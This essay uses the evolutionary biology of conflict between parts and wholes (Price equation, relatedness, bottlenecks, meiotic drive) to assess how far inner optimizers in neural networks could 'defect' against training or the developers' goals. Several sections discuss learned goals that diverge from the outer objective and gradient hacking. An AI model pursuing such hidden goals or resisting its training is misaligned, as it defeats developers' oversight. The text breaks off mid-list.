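# What evolutionary transitions in individuality teach about subordinate optimizers escaping control

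## How independent units became parts of larger ones, and what an inner optimizer is

In an evolutionary transition in individuality, units that once reproduced independently become parts of a larger unit that reproduces as a whole. Genes joined to form genomes, single cells gave rise to animals and plants, and solitary insects gave rise to colonies with queens and workers. The parts kept some ability to increase their own numbers. Some genes still get into more than their fair share of sperm, and cancer cells can keep dividing until they kill the body. Biologists study such cases as conflict between a part and its whole. A part "defects" when it gains at the expense of the whole, though the term does not imply intent.

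AI safety researchers have a related worry that training can produce a machine learning system that pursues a different goal from the one its developers trained it on. Biologists know a good deal about what keeps parts in check and when those checks fail, but how much of this applies to AI depends on how closely the two situations match.

### Genomes, bodies and colonies

Accounts of how the first genomes formed rely heavily on models, because nobody can observe the process. Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, describes a sequence in which self-copying molecules first cooperated on mineral surfaces, then moved into primitive cells, and finally joined together in chromosomes. The obstacle was parasitism, since a molecule that copies faster than its neighbours and contributes nothing to them will crowd them out. Enclosure in a cell helps, because a cell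 with a poor mix of genes grows slowly and leaves fewer daughters. Linking the genes in a chromosome helps further. Linked genes are copied together, so none can multiply faster than the rest, and a dividing cell is less likely to leave a daughter without a gene it needs. In the modelling work Szathmáry reviews, these advantages can outweigh the slower copying of a longer molecule.

Bodies arose when cells stayed attached to their parent cell after division. Bourke (2023) explains in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* that every cell in such a group descends from a single founder and is genetically identical to the others. Some of the cells produce eggs and sperm, while the rest build and maintain the body and die with it.

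Insect colonies with distinct castes began as families, each founded by one female who had mated with one male. Daughters stayed to help raise their siblings, and in the most complex species larvae now develop into either queens or workers, which have different bodies. Reproduction is less completely divided than in an animal's body, because workers in many species of ants, bees and wasps can still lay unfertilized eggs, which develop into sons.

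The biologist Leo Buss made cells and bodies central to the subject in *The Evolution of Individuality* (1987). He argued that patterns of animal development, such as the early separation of the cells that will make eggs and sperm, resulted from old contests between genetically different cell lines. He also saw the origin of bodies as part of a longer series, describing life's history as "a history of transitions between different units of selection". Buss persuaded Jon Seger, who reviewed the book in 1988, that the existence of individuals needs explaining. Seger was less sure that an embryo grown from one cell would contain enough genetic variation to drive such contests, and asked for mathematical models. Bourke later partly supported that doubt, concluding that the first bodies had few cells and so hardly any mutations, and that conflict became important only as bodies grew.

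In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry turned the series into a general theory in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*. Their broad list included the genetic code, sex and human language. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) narrows the list to events that created a new kind of individual, and sets two conditions. First, units that could replicate independently before the transition can afterwards replicate only as part of the larger unit. Second, the group has so little internal conflict that biologists can treat it as a single organism, adapted to maximize its own reproduction.

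A group can meet one of the two conditions, low conflict and mutual dependence, without meeting the other. West and colleagues find little conflict in social aphids, but the queens can still breed if someone removes the workers and soldiers. In *Melipona* bees, queens and workers depend on each other, yet substantial conflict remains. Human societies meet neither condition. Intermediate cases like these are common, and Wilmsen and Kost (2026), in *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality*, caution that it is unclear whether many of them could ever complete a transition.

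### Relatives and strangers

Some larger units form from relatives, like the cells of a body or the sisters in a colony. The biologist David Queller called these unions fraternal, and he called unions of unrelated organisms egalitarian. The standard example of an egalitarian union is the complex cell found in animals, plants and fungi, which began when one microbe engulfed another. The descendants of the engulfed microbe are the mitochondria, the compartments that supply the cell with energy.

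Relatives are alike, so any of them could in principle reproduce, and the conflict is over which of them does. Relatedness, meaning how much more likely group members are to share genes than random members of the population, largely resolves this conflict when it is high. A cell that gives up reproduction to help a genetically identical cell reproduce loses nothing genetically. This cooperation weakens when mutation makes some cells different from the rest.

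Partnerships between unrelated units, such as a cell's nucleus and its mitochondria, are valuable because neither partner can do the other's work. But the partners do not share genes by descent, so each benefits from helping the other reproduce only if both pass into the next generation together. Their conflict is therefore over routes of transmission. The evolutionary biologist Holly Elmore gives an example in her essay *Genes did misalignment first*. In many flowering plants that make both pollen and eggs, mitochondria pass to the next generation only through the eggs. A mitochondrial variant too inefficient to support pollen production can therefore spread, because the plant puts its resources into eggs instead. On Bourke's account, inheritance through one parent also brought conflict between the nucleus and the mitochondria under control, so a rule that settles one conflict can evidently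 leave room for another.

Szathmáry names kinship as the main control on conflict among relatives, and fairness in reproduction as the main control among unrelated units. The genes in a genome differ from one another and have complementary functions, so they are closer to unrelated units, even though they sit on the same chromosomes.

Biologists disagree about how much conflict there was to control at the start. Jacobus Boomsma has argued that there was next to none, because bodies and insect colonies with fixed castes arose only where founders committed to each other for life, which left helpers as closely related to their siblings as to any offspring they might have had. Bourke agrees about bodies but argues that family members in a colony could still compete, for instance over who would replace the founding queen. He adds that the first bodies were free of conflict partly because earlier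 transitions had already brought selfish genes and mitochondria under control. The disagreement matters for drawing lessons from biology, because restraining parts whose interests diverge is a different task from assembling parts whose interests already coincide.

### Training and the inner optimizer

A neural network contains a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers choose an outer objective, a formula that scores the network's performance, and run a training algorithm that adjusts the weights to improve the score. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, repeatedly estimates how a small change in each weight would affect the score and shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that improves it.

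The resulting network performs well on the outer objective, but that alone does not mean that it pursues any goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, illustrate this with a bottle cap. A designer searched for a shape that would keep water in, but the cap keeps water in without searching for anything. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" only if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented within it. By this definition, an ordinary image classifier is generally not an optimizer, but a network that predicts the results of several plans and selects the one with the best predicted result would be.

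When training produces a network of this kind, both the training algorithm and the network are optimizers. The network is the inner optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues named a "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". They reasoned that training might produce one unintentionally, because searching for a good plan can be a useful way to perform a task. In support, they cited systems whose designers had built in planning, and experiments in which recurrent networks (networks that carry information from one step to the next) had learned optimization procedures. They also acknowledged that the conditions under which inner optimizers appear were very poorly understood, and that it was unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent goal.

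Developers specify the outer objective, but an inner optimizer's goal is whatever goal happened to produce good scores during training. Inner alignment means that this goal matches the outer objective. Outer alignment means that the outer objective matches what the developers intended. A system can fail at either, so even a perfectly chosen outer objective does not guarantee inner alignment.

A simple example from Hubinger and colleagues shows how the two goals can differ. Developers train an agent to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The outer objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, a goal that gives 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise would assign the same score to everything the agent does, so the reward can't favour one goal over the other. The developers then place the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects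 that are not doors. An agent that learned to reach doors goes to a blue door, while one that learned to reach red things navigates just as skilfully to a red object, which is not the goal the developers intended.

More training in the original mazes would not expose the problem, because both agents already score perfectly there. Once training ends, the agent computes its actions using the learned goal, not the outer objective.

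### Two comparisons with evolution

Writers on AI often compare this situation with evolution, and two different comparisons tend to run together.

One comparison for an inner optimizer comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured organisms that passed on their genes, and it produced human brains, which plan and pursue goals. Few people aim to spread their genes, and some decide not to have children. In this comparison, natural selection corresponds to the training algorithm, genetic fitness to the outer objective, and a human being to the inner optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues use it to explain their terms, but call it only an "evocative analogy" and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

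The other comparison is with parts of an organism that multiply within it and damage it, such as a gene that gets into more than half of the sperm or a cell that divides uncontrollably. A person's decision not to have children is different because the person is the whole organism, and no part of the body has gained copies at the expense of the others.

The two problems also call for different remedies. If a whole network has learned the wrong goal, developers can look for training situations that separate the wrong goal from the right one, such as mazes with blue doors. If a part is multiplying at the expense of the whole, the remedy in biology is to remove its opportunity to multiply or what it gains by doing so. Frank (2003) states in *Repression of Competition and the Evolution of Cooperation* that, in social groups generally, members who cannot compete with their neighbours can do better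 only by making the group do better.

Elmore makes a similar distinction when discussing gradient hacking, the possibility that a model, or something inside it, influences how training changes it. She distinguishes a whole model with its own goals, which she compares to a human mind, from circuits within a model that persist because training fails to rewrite them, which she compares to selfish genes. She then suggests cancer as the closest biological match for the whole model. This blurs her distinction, because cancer is a lineage of cells multiplying inside a body, and a model that has learned the wrong goal has no larger body around it.

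Hubinger and colleagues, who introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", stress that it is simply a neural network running an optimization process, not a "subagent" that has emerged inside the network. An inner optimizer is therefore not necessarily comparable to a defecting part, and anyone who wants to apply the biology of defecting parts has to show that there are parts to which it could apply.

### The correspondence to be tested

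For the comparison to hold, an AI system needs counterparts to the part, the whole, the process that copies the parts, and the benefit a part gains by defecting. The possible counterparts depend on whether the system is one network or a population of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

| Case | Part | Whole | How parts are copied | Gain from defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
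| Genome | Gene | Genome, with the organism it helps to build | DNA replication and transmission to offspring | Presence in more than the fair half of offspring |
| Body | Cell | Body | Cell division | More descendant cells |
| Insect colony | Worker | Colony | Egg-laying | Sons of its own in place of the queen's |
| One neural network | Group of weights that together perform some computation | Network | Unclear: training changes weights in place | Persistence through training, at the cost of a worse score |
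| Population of AI agents | Agent, or a behaviour that agents imitate | Team or organization that the agents serve | Duplication of models or instructions, and imitation | More copies or imitators, at the cost of the shared task |

For a single network, copying is the doubtful part of the analogy. Theories of multilevel selection trace conflict between levels to reproduction. *Multilevel selection as Bayesian inference, major transitions in individuality as structure learning* (2019) describes this conflict as arising when parts do not replicate fully in step with the collective. Gradient descent does not appear to replicate anything. Elmore in effect suggests replacing reproduction with persistence. She expects circuits to escape revision when the training signal does not reach them or when disturbing them would worsen the score. But a circuit that persists for the second reason may simply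 be useful. It would count as defecting only if the network could have scored better without it and training had failed to find that better solution.

Another mismatch is that the ancestors of cells and mitochondria once lived independently, but no circuit ever did. This is probably less serious than it looks, because a part can start to evolve in its own right without having been independent beforehand. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) gives the example of transmissible cancers, which began as cells in one animal's body and now spread between animals as evolving lineages. The part must still be able to reproduce and pass its traits to its descendants.

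Populations of AI agents come closer on this point, because people and programs can copy models and instructions. But Rainey describes today's large language models as systems that persist and change through retraining without reproducing independently. The whole is also harder to identify than in biology. Wilmsen and Kost note that microbial biofilms regularly break up and re-form from new combinations of cells, so selection cannot act on the combination as a unit. Similarly, a team of agents that a company assembles for one task and then disbands leaves no offspring teams for selection to favour.

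## Selection within groups against selection between groups

A part that defects leaves more descendants than its neighbours, but a whole with many defectors leaves fewer than other wholes do. Selection therefore works in opposite directions at the two levels, and whether defection spreads depends on which effect is larger. In the early 1970s George Price published an equation that puts both effects on the same scale.

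### The two-level Price equation

Imagine a population divided into groups of equal size, in which every individual either cooperates or defects. Let x be 1 for a cooperator and 0 for a defector, and let p be the share of cooperators in a group. An individual leaves w offspring, the members of its group leave W on average, and the members of the whole population leave w̄ on average. If offspring always take after their parent, the share of cooperators in the population changes from one generation to the next by

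Δp̄ = Cov(W, p) / w̄ + E[Cov(w, x)] / w̄

The first term, Cov(W, p), measures selection between groups. It is the covariance between a group's average output and its share of cooperators. A covariance is positive when two quantities rise and fall together and negative when one rises as the other falls. The term is positive if cooperation makes groups more productive, and zero if every group has the same share of cooperators.

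The second term measures selection within groups. Cov(w, x) is the covariance, within each group, between an individual's number of offspring and whether it cooperates, and E averages this over all groups. The term is negative when defectors leave more offspring than the cooperators in their group. Dividing by w̄ turns both terms into changes in the share of cooperators. The full equation also has a term for differences between offspring and their parents, such as those caused by mutation, but that term is zero here.

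Suppose one group of ten has eight cooperators and another has two, with defectors making up the rest. A cooperator leaves 5p offspring, where p is the fraction of cooperators in its group, so everyone does better in a more cooperative group. A defector leaves 1 + 5p, because it gets the same benefit without giving up one offspring to cooperate.

| | First group | Second group | Whole population |
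|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 8 of 10 (0.80) | 2 of 10 (0.20) | 10 of 20 (0.50) |
| Offspring of each cooperator | 4 | 1 | |
| Offspring of each defector | 5 | 2 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 32 of 42 (0.762) | 2 of 18 (0.111) | 34 of 60 (0.567) |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises from 0.50 to 0.567 in the whole population, because the more cooperative group produces 42 of the 60 offspring. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. The groups average 4.2 and 1.8 offspring per member, and the population averages 3. In the equation's first term, the covariance between groups is 0.36, which contributes 0.36/3, or +0.12. In the second, the covariance within each group is −0.16, which contributes −0.16/3, or −0.053. The two terms sum to the rise of 0.067.

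Now suppose both groups start with five cooperators and five defectors. The costs, the benefits and the overall share of cooperators are the same as before. But the groups no longer differ, so the between-group term is zero. Cooperators leave 2.5 offspring each and defectors leave 3.5, and the share of cooperators falls to 0.417.

The rise in the first case would not last by itself either. If offspring stayed in their parents' groups and the groups kept growing by the same rules, the overall share of cooperators would peak at about 0.64 in the third generation. It would then decline, because the more cooperative group would make up nearly the whole population and defectors would still be gaining inside it. Cooperation persists only if some process keeps re-creating differences between groups.

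Relatedness, r, measures those differences. For a trait like this one, it is the fraction of the population's total variance that lies between groups. In the first case the variance between groups is 0.09 and the total variance is 0.25, so r is 0.36. In the second case r is zero. With these costs and benefits, the between-group term is proportional to 4r and the within-group term to 1 − r, so cooperators gain whenever r is above 0.2.

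### How much competition relatedness leaves

In the example, individuals either cooperate or they do not. Frank treats competition as a matter of degree and works out how much of it selection will favour. Each individual has a level of competitiveness, z, between 0 and 1, and its fitness is

w = (z / z̄) × (1 − z̄)

where z̄ is the average competitiveness in its group. The first factor is the individual's share of the group's resources, compared with an equal share. The second is the productivity of the group, which drops as its members compete harder. Overgrazing is one of Frank's examples, since someone who grazes more animals than the neighbours gets ahead of them while the total yield of the pasture falls.

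To find where competitiveness settles, suppose that everyone starts at the same level, z*, and that a gene appears which raises it by a tiny amount, d. A carrier's own competitiveness rises by d. The average in its group rises by r × d, because its relatives are likely to carry the gene too. The carrier's share of resources therefore grows by a proportion (1 − r)d/z*, while the group's productivity shrinks by a proportion rd/(1 − z*). The gene spreads if the gain is larger than the loss, and a gene for less competitiveness spreads if the loss is larger. Competitiveness stops changing when the two are equal:

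(1 − r) / z* = r / (1 − z*)

The solution is z* = 1 − r. Everyone is then equally competitive and gets an equal share, so fitness equals the group's productivity, 1 − z* = r.

A group of clones (relatedness r = 1) has no internal competition and is fully productive. When r is one half, competition wastes half of the group's potential output, and as r approaches zero it wastes nearly all of it. Each member still gets only an equal share, but an individual that held back alone would get less. Frank's r includes the individual itself, so a group of ten unrelated members has an r of 0.1. His full model also lets members police one another, which selection favours when relatedness is too low for self-restraint to achieve much.

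The exact value 1 − r is a long-run prediction that depends on Frank's formula for fitness, in which productivity falls in a straight line as competition rises. A different formula would give a different number, although higher relatedness would still favour more restraint. Brandvain and Wade (2007), in *The evolution of competition and policing*, rebuilt the model with explicit genes in families of full siblings (r = 1/2) and half siblings (r = 1/4). With selection among and within families combined, competitiveness settled at 1/2 and 3/4, as Frank's result predicts. Selection among families against a competitive gene was exactly half as strong for half siblings as for full siblings. But they also found many stable mixtures of strong competitors and more restrained individuals. A new mutant closer to Frank's value could invade such a mixture, but until one appeared, the population could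 stay away from that value.

### Keeping the parts alike

If the members of a group are identical, no heritable difference can let one out-reproduce the others, so the within-group term of the Price equation is zero. Several features of life cycles bring groups close to this state by reducing variation among members, without requiring any member to detect or punish a defector.

The most widespread defense against defectors is the single-cell bottleneck, in which a new body grows from one cell, such as a fertilized egg or a spore. Even if the parent's body contained both cooperating and defecting cells, each offspring begins with only one type. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin (2024), in *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity*, explain why this works. A selfish mutant may do well by exploiting the cells around it in the body where it arose. But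 any offspring it founds will consist entirely of selfish cells, with no cooperators to exploit, and will compete poorly with other bodies.

Suppose that each of the 60 offspring in the earlier example starts a new group alone, and that all the new groups grow to the same size. The 34 cooperators start groups of only cooperators, whose members leave five offspring each, while the 26 defectors start groups of only defectors, whose members leave one each. In a single generation, the share of cooperators rises from 0.567 to 0.867.

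A bottleneck removes only the variation that exists when the new body is founded. Cells mutate as the body grows, which is how cancers start. Many organisms also sometimes bypass the bottleneck. The freshwater animal *Hydra* often reproduces by budding off a miniature adult made of many cells. These cells may differ genetically, although occasional sexual reproduction restores uniformity. Many plants and red algae can reproduce from fragments. In other species, separate bodies fuse after each has grown from a single cell. Howe and colleagues cite colonial sea squirts in which, after two colonies fuse, some cell lineages produce only eggs and sperm and contribute nothing to the shared body. Species whose bodies fuse generally have genetic recognition systems that restrict fusion to close relatives.

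Mitochondria pose the same problem inside cells, where they multiply and carry their own DNA. If an embryo received them from both parents, two unrelated lineages would share every cell, and a variant that copied itself faster could displace the other even if it supplied less energy. In most animals and plants, mitochondria come from only one parent, usually the mother. The mitochondria in an offspring therefore differ little from one another, and a harmful variant mostly stays in the family line it harms.

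Maternal inheritance fails when some of the father's mitochondria survive in the embryo, and it does nothing about new mutations among the mother's own. It also doesn't stop plant mitochondria that spread by suppressing pollen production, because they conflict with the nucleus, not with one another.

The third mechanism is early separation of the germ line, the cells that will give rise to eggs and sperm. Some animals set these cells aside very early in development. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does so after only four cell divisions, and if an experimenter removes them, the worm develops normally but has no eggs or sperm. After the separation, a mutant cell elsewhere in the body can multiply, but its descendants die with the body. Earlier separation therefore leaves less time for a mutant lineage to reach the next generation.

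Mutations can still occur before the germ line separates from the rest of the body, or in the germ line itself. Plants, fungi and many simple animals have no early separation, and the same stem cells can produce both body tissue and reproductive cells throughout adult life. An early germ line also does not protect the body from its own cells during its lifetime. It only prevents the damage from being inherited, unless the cells reach offspring by another route, as in the fusing sea squirts.

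### Amoebae and fungi at low relatedness

If relatedness limits competition within groups, then lowering it experimentally should let defectors spread. The social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* is convenient for testing this. It normally lives in soil as separate cells, but when food runs out the cells gather into a fruiting body. About 20 per cent of them die to form a stalk, which lifts the rest, the spores, to where they can disperse. A lineage defects, or "cheats" as experimenters call it, if it contributes more than its fair share of cells to the spores.

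Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues published the main experiment in 2011. *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG* (Walker, Sherpa and colleagues, 2023) describes its design and reports the later sequencing of the amoebae. Kuzdzal-Fick's team started 24 lines from a single laboratory strain. In each round, about a million spores hatched, fed on bacteria, multiplied and formed fruiting bodies. The researchers then collected the new spores, mixed them thoroughly and spread another million on a fresh plate. Because of this mixing, a new mutant was almost always surrounded by cells that lacked its mutation and that it could exploit.

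After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations of cells, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to cheat their ancestor. Amoebae that had lost the ability to form a fruiting body when grown alone made up 31 per cent of the cells on average, and 69 per cent in the line with the most. When the researchers mixed these amoebae with the ancestor, spore production fell sharply as their proportion increased.

Walker and colleagues found mutations in the same gene, *grlG*, in more than half of the lines, which would be very unlikely if the mutations had spread by chance. The non-fruiting types might still have spread because they were better at feeding, since earlier work had linked the gene to hunting bacteria. To check, the team examined amoebae from a similar experiment in which researchers moved the cells to new plates every 48 hours, before they could form fruiting bodies. Non-fruiting types increased little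 under those conditions. The control used different strains, so the match is imperfect, but the result suggests that the advantage arose during the social stage.

Results from mixtures of natural strains are less clear. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010) combined eight wild strains of the same amoeba and kept twelve populations at high relatedness and twelve at low. A single strain took over every population at high relatedness, while three predominated at low relatedness. They did not find that cheating explained the difference. Changing relatedness can evidently alter which types succeed for other reasons, so an experimenter has to show that the successful types are exploiting their neighbours.

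The 2011 experiment also had no matching lines at high relatedness. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) made that comparison in the bread mould *Neurospora crassa*. This fungus grows as a network of filaments, and neighbouring colonies of the same strain readily fuse. Nuclei can then move through the shared network, so the parts that cooperate or defect are mainly the nuclei.

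Bastiaans and colleagues ran eight lines of an ordinary strain and eight of a mutant strain that cannot fuse. At each transfer they spread one per cent of the spores densely over fresh medium. The ordinary spores grew together into a single colony containing nuclei from many spores, so relatedness among the nuclei was low once mutations appeared. Each spore of the non-fusing strain grew into a separate colony whose nuclei remained clonal.

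After 31 transfers (about 205 generations), spore production had fallen in all eight low-relatedness lines, to a third of the original level on average, but had not changed significantly at high relatedness. Every low-relatedness line contained types that produced few spores when grown alone, and most of these types did better than the ancestor when grown with it. They succeeded mainly by reducing the ancestor's spore production, while their own hardly increased. Two of the cheaters lost their advantage when the researchers paired them with a strain with which they could not fuse.

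Both treatments passed through single-celled spores at every transfer, but in the low-relatedness lines, fusion undid the effect of this bottleneck almost immediately. A life cycle with a single-cell stage can therefore still give defectors an opportunity if the descendants of different founding cells mix afterwards.

Three of the eight high-relatedness lines also contained low-yield types, which had reached 10, 28 and 53 per cent of the spores after ten further transfers. The evidence that these types yielded less is weaker, because the difference was significant only on the more lenient of two statistical tests. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that such types may live off enzymes or other materials leaking from neighbouring colonies, which preventing fusion would not stop. If so, wholes can exploit one another even when each is internally uniform.

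Defectors also did not usually take over. After 41 transfers they had completely replaced the cooperative type in only one of the eight low-relatedness lines, and in six of the others their share had fallen since the 31st transfer. In one line that the researchers tested, defectors had an advantage when rare and a disadvantage when common. Low relatedness was enough to cut output severely, but in most lines it produced a lasting mixture of the two types, much like the stable mixtures in Brandvain and Wade's model.

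### Defectors as a stage in reproduction

Defectors only did damage in the amoebae and the mould, but a third experiment gave them a function. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) grew the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* in tubes of still broth. Some mutants produce a glue that holds cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is more oxygen. Making glue takes resources, so mutants that stop making it but still benefit from the mat can spread. As they multiply, the mat weakens and eventually sinks.

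The mat has no obvious way to reproduce. The cells without glue, on the other hand, can leave and might later mutate back into mat-formers. Hammerschmidt and colleagues compared two life cycles that differed in how they treated these defectors:

- In the "cheat-embracing" cycle, a mat grew for six days and had to be intact at the end. The researchers then transferred only cells without glue to fresh broth. Within three days these had to produce mat-forming cells again, and a single colony of the commonest mat-forming type founded the next generation.
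- In the "cheat-purging" cycle, the timing was the same, but the researchers transferred only mat-forming cells at both steps.

Each treatment had 120 lines in 15 populations of eight. When a line failed, a randomly chosen surviving line from the same population replaced it, so lines competed much as organisms do. In an earlier trial of the cheat-embracing cycle without this replacement, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats had not produced any cells without glue in time.

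After ten generations, lines in both treatments had become better at leaving new mats. In the cheat-purging lines, the number of cells per mat also rose, and the improvement in individual cells was enough to explain the lines' success. In the cheat-embracing lines, the number of cells per mat fell. These lines had become better at switching between the two cell types at the right time, which did not improve cell growth. The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch, a repetitive stretch of DNA that easily gained or lost a letter, turning glue production off or on.

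Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpret this as the beginning of a shift in selection from cells to groups, with the former defectors acting as a primitive germ line. The evidence for the overall pattern is moderate, because the improvement in the cheat-embracing lines was only just significant and the switch arose in one population out of 15. "Cell fitness" here means the number of cells in a mat after six days. Over many nine-day cycles, the cells of a successful line leave more descendants too, so the cells gave up only short-term growth.

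Even so, the comparison between the treatments is informative because both had bottlenecks and competition between lines. Cells evolved to grow less well and serve the group better only under the cycle that required them to do something other than grow well. Suppressing defectors kept the interests of cells and mats aligned, but left selection between mats little to act on besides the quality of individual cells.

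### Clonal groups across the tree of life

Complex bodies took far longer to evolve than any laboratory experiment can last. To look for an effect of relatedness on that timescale, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) compared 168 species in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, sorting them by how their groups form. In 149 species, cells stay with their parent cell after division, so the group is clonal. In the other 19, separate cells come together, as the social amoebae do, and the group may contain unrelated cells.

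The comparison covered 17 lineages in which multicellular groups had evolved. Of the 12 with clonal groups, nine had become obligately multicellular, meaning the species can complete its life cycle only as a multicellular organism. None of the five with potentially non-clonal groups had done so. Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. They had about 100 times as many cells and three times the proportion of sterile ones, but the data varied so much that neither difference was statistically significant.

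These results fit the theory well, although there are few independent origins to compare, and other factors, such as habitat, differ along with relatedness. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) analyses 14 origins of multicellularity. All eight lineages that originated in water formed clonal groups, compared with two of the six that originated on land. Six of the aquatic lineages became obligately multicellular, but only one of the terrestrial lineages did, the fungi. Water currents may make it easier for cells to stay attached than to find one another again. The fungi do form clonal groups, which supports the view that clonality matters, but it is not sufficient, because some clonal lineages never became obligately multicellular.

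Howe and colleagues tested whether organisms that start every generation from a single cell are more complex than those that sometimes reproduce from buds or fragments, as the importance of clonal beginnings might suggest. Across 129 lineages that were already obligately multicellular, they found no significant link between this strict bottleneck and the number of cells or cell types. They suggest that an occasional bottleneck may be enough to suppress selfish cell lineages, and some of the organisms they counted as lacking a strict bottleneck may pass through hidden ones, as when a plant grows a new branch from a few stem cells.

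Species with an early-separated germ line had more types of cell for their size, but this pattern came from animals and disappeared when they were excluded. An early germ line reduces conflict, which could explain the pattern, but it may also free the remaining cells to specialize, since they no longer have to retain the ability to make eggs or sperm. The comparative evidence is therefore stronger for the claim that bodies need clonal groups to get started than for the claim that each further reduction in conflict makes bodies more complex.

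### Two accounts of the same change

Many biologists would object to describing any of this as a struggle between levels, because they think kin selection already explains when cooperation spreads and selection between groups adds nothing. William Hamilton, who developed the theory of kin selection in the 1960s, compared the fitness an individual loses through an act with the fitness others gain from it, weighted by relatedness. Cooperation spreads when the weighted gain is larger than the loss.

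The two-group example can also be worked out this way. A cooperator gives up one offspring and adds five to its group, counting its own share of the benefit. With r measured in the same way, cooperation spreads if 5r is greater than 1, which is a rearrangement of the Price equation's condition that 4r must be greater than 1 − r. The size of the change is also the same. When r is 0.36, the weighted benefit minus the cost is 0.8, and multiplying by the total variance (0.25) and dividing by average fitness (3) gives 0.067 again. The two methods also agree on Frank's result, which he derived using relatedness and Brandvain and Wade recovered by adding up selection among and within families.

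The choice of account matters more for claims about causes. Suppose some cells divide faster than others, and their groups have no effect on how fast they divide. Groups with more of the fast cells will still grow more, so the between-group term of the Price equation will be positive. The cheat-purging bacteria were close to this case, because better cells accounted for the success of their lines. A positive between-group term therefore does not by itself show that a whole has gained any control over its parts. Hammerschmidt and colleagues could make a case for such control in the other treatment only because the success of the lines and the growth of the cells had changed in opposite directions.

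The conclusions about defection are the same under either account. Both predict that cooperators will rise to 0.567 in one case and fall to 0.417 in the other. Both also predict that making the parts of a whole identical removes the advantage of competing inside it, because the within-group covariance is zero in one account and r is 1 in the other. Exact copies of one AI model would also count as clones under either account, as long as they stayed identical. Both accounts rely on counting descendants, so there is nothing to measure when the parts of a system leave no copies of themselves.

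## Fair inheritance of genes and the suppression of genes that cheat

A bottleneck limits conflict among the cells of a body by making them alike. The genes in a genome have to differ because they do different jobs, so a shared route into the next generation limits conflict among them instead. When an animal makes sperm or eggs, the two versions of a gene it carries normally have an equal chance of getting in, so a version can usually leave more copies only by helping the animal leave more offspring. Some genes get around this rule, and other genes in the same genome often evolve to silence them, but a few have gone unsilenced for a very long time.

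### Equal chances in meiosis

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm, eggs and spores, passes on one of the two at random, so when there are many offspring, each copy ends up in about half of them.

Suppose an animal leaves ten offspring. A gene that it carries on only one of a pair of chromosomes will be in about five of them. If a mutation in that gene helps the animal leave twelve offspring, the gene will be in about six, but so will every other gene that the animal carries in a single copy, and the mutated gene gains no more than the others.

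Now suppose that a gene gets into 90 per cent of the offspring but harms the animal, so the animal has only six. The gene will be in 5.4 of them on average, more than the five it would otherwise have reached, so it can spread. Most other single-copy genes will be in only three. Genes close by on the same chromosome are an exception, because they are usually inherited with the harmful gene and share its gain.

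The biologist Egbert Leigh argued in *Adaptation and Diversity* (1971) that a gene that gains at the organism's expense harms nearly all the others. Because the other genes are far more numerous, a mutation that suppresses the selfish gene can arise in many places, and selection will favour it. Leigh compared the genome to a "parliament of genes", in which the majority is likely to prevail. He supported the argument with a model of one case, a gene that skews the sex ratio. Scott and West later worked out when the argument should hold more generally, in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes* (2019).

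A selfish genetic element is a stretch of DNA that raises its own transmission without benefiting the organism, or while harming it. *Selfish genetic elements* (Ågren and Clark, 2018) traces the first observations to 1928, when Sergey Gershenson reported an X chromosome in a fruit fly that produced too many daughters. Such elements spread in two main ways. Transposable elements insert extra copies of themselves elsewhere in the genome, and they make up 30 to 80 per cent of the DNA of many animals and plants. Meiotic drivers get into more than half of the offspring by disabling or outcompeting the sperm, eggs or spores that lack them. The term also covers drivers that act after meiosis.

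Both methods depend on sex. In an asexual lineage, a harmful element stays with the same genes and dies out with them if they do badly. Sexual reproduction moves the element into new genomes each generation, so it can separate from the genes it has harmed.

### How one chromosome disables its rival

The best-studied driver is Segregation Distorter (SD), a variant of chromosome 2 in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It acts in males that carry one SD chromosome and one ordinary chromosome 2. Half of the developing sperm receive each chromosome, as usual, but most of those with the ordinary one fail to mature, so nearly all of the male's offspring inherit SD.

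Two places on the chromosome matter most. One is the distorter itself, a shortened duplicate of the gene for RanGAP, a protein that helps control traffic into and out of the cell nucleus. The other is the target, called Responder, where one short DNA sequence repeats many times over. Edvalson, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter*, describe chromosomes with roughly 300 to 1,500 repeats as sensitive and those with fewer than 100 as insensitive. An SD chromosome combines the distorter with an insensitive target. Drive then takes place in four steps:

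1. The shortened gene makes a RanGAP protein that lacks 234 amino acids at one end, including the signal for leaving the nucleus. Some of the protein therefore builds up inside, as *Functional Significance of Satellite DNAs* explains.
2. The misplaced RanGAP traps a partner protein, Ran, in the nucleus. According to Gingell and McLean (2020), in *A Protamine Knockdown Mimics the Function of Sd in Drosophila melanogaster*, this disrupts the import of other proteins.
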